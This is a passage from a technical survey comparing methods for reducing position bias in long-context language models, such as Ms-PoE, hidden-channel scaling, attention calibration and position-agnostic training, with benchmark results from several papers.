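Fixed ratios are faster than ratios set for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe Ms-PoE as adding no overhead, and it needs the attention of only one token per layer to rank the heads. But Lv and colleagues found that Ms-PoE recomputes attention, and their own method ran 1.45 times as fast. Ms-PoE also works poorly with caching, because its ratios depend on the attention of the prompt's last token and therefore on the question. A new question about the same documents can change the ranking of the heads, and the cached computation for the documents then can't be reused.

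The second retest, *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), found that Ms-PoE made some models much worse. On key lookup with 140 pairs, about 10,000 tokens, Ms-PoE at its default settings raised the longer-window version of Vicuna-7B from 20.0% to 32.3% and left Mistral-7B almost unchanged, but Google's Gemma-1.1-7B fell from 82.3% to 0.0% and Qwen1.5-7B from 79.6% to 2.2%.

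On questions with 20 passages, the same two models did not collapse. With the gold passage tenth, Gemma rose from 28.2% to 31.6% and Qwen1.5 fell from 52.2% to 48.2%. One possible cause is that copying a random string, unlike answering from prose, needs exact positions. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Gemma 7B that attend to exactly the previous token. Ms-PoE divides positions by 1.2 to 1.8, which puts the previous token between 0.56 and 0.83 of a place away, and a head tuned to a distance of 1 might miss it. This is a guess, and Yu and colleagues report only that the output became unstable.

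In their LongBench results, Ms-PoE raises the scores of four models by 0.1 to 1.8 points and lowers Qwen1.5's by 4.9. Mistral-7B's reported score falls from 43.8 to 24.7, but this is probably a copying error, because four of the six task scores behind the 24.7 are identical to those in Gemma's row.

### Positions stored in the model's vectors

Besides using RoPE, a transformer can infer a token's position from the causal mask and store it in the token's vector. Yu and colleagues tested whether this matters when Mistral-7B has to find a key among 50 pairs. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the mask so that tokens in the correct pair could attend only to tokens within that pair, as if it came first in the text. They then measured attention in layers 15 to 20, which they had not changed.

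Attention to the correct pair rose at every position, and in the middle of the list it nearly matched attention at the beginning. Giving the pair the first pair's position numbers through RoPE had a weaker effect, and it lowered accuracy when the pair was near the end. This is good evidence that the vectors carry the advantage of the start, but the altered mask also kept the pair's tokens from mixing with the content of earlier pairs, which could by itself have made them easier to find.

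A token's vector has thousands of entries, called channels. Yu and colleagues looked for channels whose value rises or falls steadily with position. They averaged the vectors over 2,000 random texts of 1,000 tokens, kept the channels that changed steadily in more than a quarter of the layers, and took the ten smoothest. They multiplied each candidate by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 and chose the best setting on 100 key-lookup examples. The search takes about ten minutes, compared with nearly three days for trying every channel. They apply the change only to the attention of the prompt's last token, and only in middle layers, because applying it more widely made the output unstable.

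Multiplying the channel by a factor above 1 shifts attention towards the beginning of the text, and a negative factor shifts it towards the end. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of each model unchanged and with one channel scaled. The left half covers a gold passage in tenth place among 20, and the right half gives the average over five positions in a list of 140 pairs.

| Model | Tenth passage, unchanged | Tenth passage, scaled | Key lookup, unchanged | Key lookup, scaled |
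|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.6 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.4 | 45.0 | 71.0 | 53.9 |
| Vicuna-7B-16K | 46.8 | 53.6 | 20.0 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.2 | 63.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 28.2 | 36.0 | 82.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 52.2 | 53.6 | 79.6 | 92.5 |

The method also works on models without RoPE. MPT-30B, which uses ALiBi, improved from 50.7% to 65.9% on key lookup. The method clearly failed on Llama-2-13B. Some models lost accuracy at the start of the list, as expected, since the method moves attention away from it. LongBench scores rose by at most 1.3 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to position mattering little in those tasks. They add that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect on retrieval tests, so the method may not improve them.

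### Scaling the weight on the first token

Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, trace the advantage of text at the start of the context to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Tokens near the start have fewer earlier tokens to attend to, so they give more of their attention to the first token than later tokens do. They found that tokens that attend strongly to the first token also receive more attention when the model writes its answer.

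To test this, they lowered the weight that tokens in the first two of ten passages gave to the first token, and raised it for the fifth and sixth passages. The model's attention to those passages when predicting the next word moved in the same direction. Their method applies this adjustment across the whole prompt. In the middle layers, it finds the passages with more than their share of highly attended tokens, lowers those passages' weight on the first token, and raises it for the others. Rescaling the weights to sum to one again made the results considerably worse, so Qiang and colleagues omitted that step.

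With 20 passages and all 2,655 questions from the original experiment, average accuracy rose from 34.3% to 37.9% for Llama-2-7B, from 50.6% to 51.4% for Vicuna-7B, from 37.0% to 37.9% for Tulu-2-7B and from 60.2% to 60.7% for Qwen1.5-7B. The scores by position don't fit the explanation very well. Llama-2 gained 3 to 4.5 points at each of the five positions, so its position gap only narrowed from 11.7 points to 11.1, and its improvement wasn't mainly a correction of position bias. Qwen1.5's gap stayed at about 17 points. Only Vicuna's narrowed noticeably, from 17.7 to 14.8.

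Qiang and colleagues also tested the single-channel method independently. On lookup among 50 pairs, Llama-2-7B rose from 42.3% to 61.8% and Vicuna-7B from 46.3% to 77.0%, while Tulu-2 barely changed and Qwen1.5 fell from 99.1% to 94.6%. With 20 passages, Llama-2 and Tulu-2 gained 6 and 12 points relative to the unchanged models, while Vicuna and Qwen1.5 lost 2 to 3.5 points. The passage comparison is approximate because the single-channel runs used only the first 500 questions. Adding first-token scaling gave another 0.4 to 1.1 points.

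### Subtracting the bias from attention

The methods so far change what goes into the attention scores. Attention calibration, the method of Hsieh and colleagues, corrects the weights that come out. It assumes that the average attention to passage x in place k is a sum,

$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

where rel(x) is the relevance of the passage to the question, bias(k) is the effect of the place, and ε is noise. If the same dummy passage is put in each place in turn, its relevance stays constant and only the bias changes. Subtracting the dummy's attention from the real passage's attention in the same place therefore leaves the relevance, plus a constant.

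The program then redistributes the attention among the passages in proportion to $e^{\text{rel}/t}$, where t is a small constant (0.00005 in their runs), without changing the total. In an invented example with three passages, the average attention per token, in ten-thousandths, is 5.0, 3.0 and 4.5, and the dummy gets 4.0, 1.0 and 3.8 in the same places, so rel is 1.0, 2.0 and 0.7. Calibration raises the middle passage's share of the attention from 24%, the smallest of the three, to 83%.

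Hsieh and colleagues tested the assumption on 100 questions with 20 passages each. If it holds, whichever of two passages gets more attention in one position should also get more in any other. This was true of 72% of the pairs they compared, against 50% expected by chance, so the formula is only a rough description, but it is still useful for ranking passages. With the gold passage in the middle of the 20, it was among the three passages with the most raw attention for 20.5% of questions, hardly better than the 15% expected by chance. Calibration raised this to 68.3%, compared with 58.2% when passages were scored by how well they predict the question, as in LongLLMLingua.

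Answer accuracy improves less. The table gives it in percent for 20 passages. The program calibrated only the last 16 of the 32 layers, because changing earlier layers sometimes made the output unstable.

| Model | 1st | 10th | 20th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-16K, unchanged | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Vicuna-7B-16K, calibrated | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 58.1 |
| Tulu-2-7B, unchanged | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
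| Tulu-2-7B, calibrated | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 53.9 |

Calibration raised Tulu-2's accuracy or left it unchanged at all three positions. It raised Vicuna's accuracy by 9 points when the gold passage was in the middle, but lowered it by 5.5 points when the passage was first. Many retrieval systems put the best passage first, so the loss at the start matters. If the gold passage is first for more than about 47% of questions, and tenth or last equally often for the rest, Vicuna is more accurate without calibration. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a position bias can help when it fits the layout of the text.

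Calibration doesn't reliably beat reordering the passages. Attention sorting averaged 62.9% for Vicuna on the same test, almost 5 points more than calibration, but only 44.6% for Tulu-2. Hsieh and colleagues also sorted passages by LongLLMLingua's relevance score and then calibrated, which raised Vicuna from 59.9% to 62.2% and Tulu-2 from 43.9% to 47.3%. Both sorted versions of Tulu-2 scored below calibration in the original order.

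The method is expensive, since measuring the bias takes one extra run of the model for each place, or 20 runs for 20 passages.

In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) applied calibration to retrievers, where position can cause errors before the language model receives any text. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's vector with the vector of each article alone. In two strong multilingual models, the document's vector best represented whichever article came first. A search for information in the second or third article could therefore miss the document.

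Their correction needs two runs instead of one per position. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives every block the same total attention from the token that represents the document, leaving the distribution inside each block unchanged. This made the document's vector reflect the later articles more. Equal shares suit a vector that should cover the whole document, but they would work poorly for answering a question from 20 passages when 19 of them should get little attention.

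### Making the order irrelevant

Wang and colleagues, in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, go further than balancing attention. Their method, which needs no training, lets passages attend to each other in both directions and ignores their order, so the position gap is zero by construction. A zero gap doesn't guarantee good answers, because accuracy could be the same in every order but only as high as it was at the worst position.

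The method needs extra computation, which Wang and colleagues name as its limitation. Under the causal mask, each of 20 passages can attend to the passages before it, which makes 190 pairs. Letting passages attend to each other in both directions raises this to 380, and the model also has to compute an arrangement that doesn't depend on the passages' order in the prompt. The program also needs the start and end of each passage. The method would lose information in a novel or a contract, where the order of the passages matters.

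### Training against the position effect

Of the approaches covered here, only training leaves the finished model running at its usual speed. If the useful passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in the training examples, neglecting the middle does not lower the model's training loss.

*Never Lost in the Middle* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces position-agnostic decompositional training for question answering. The training examples put the relevant passages at different positions among the distractors, and the model learns to answer in steps, identifying those passages before answering. An and colleagues (2024) also trained their model, FILM, on examples with the key information spread over many positions. The drawback, as Hsieh and colleagues note, is that collecting data and tuning the model takes resources, and developers must repeat this work for each new model.

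*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) uses the gap between positions to train the model. Its method is distillation, which normally trains one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another, but here a single model serves as both. The model's output with the gold passage in a favourable position becomes the target for the same question with the passage in an unfavourable one. If the model gives "Röntgen" a probability of 0.8 when the list of laureates comes first and 0.4 when it comes tenth (invented numbers), training raises the second figure towards the first. The method needs no human-written answers, but it cannot teach the model to do better than it already does at its best position. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored well below its oracle accuracy even at its best position, and distillation between positions would not reduce that difference.
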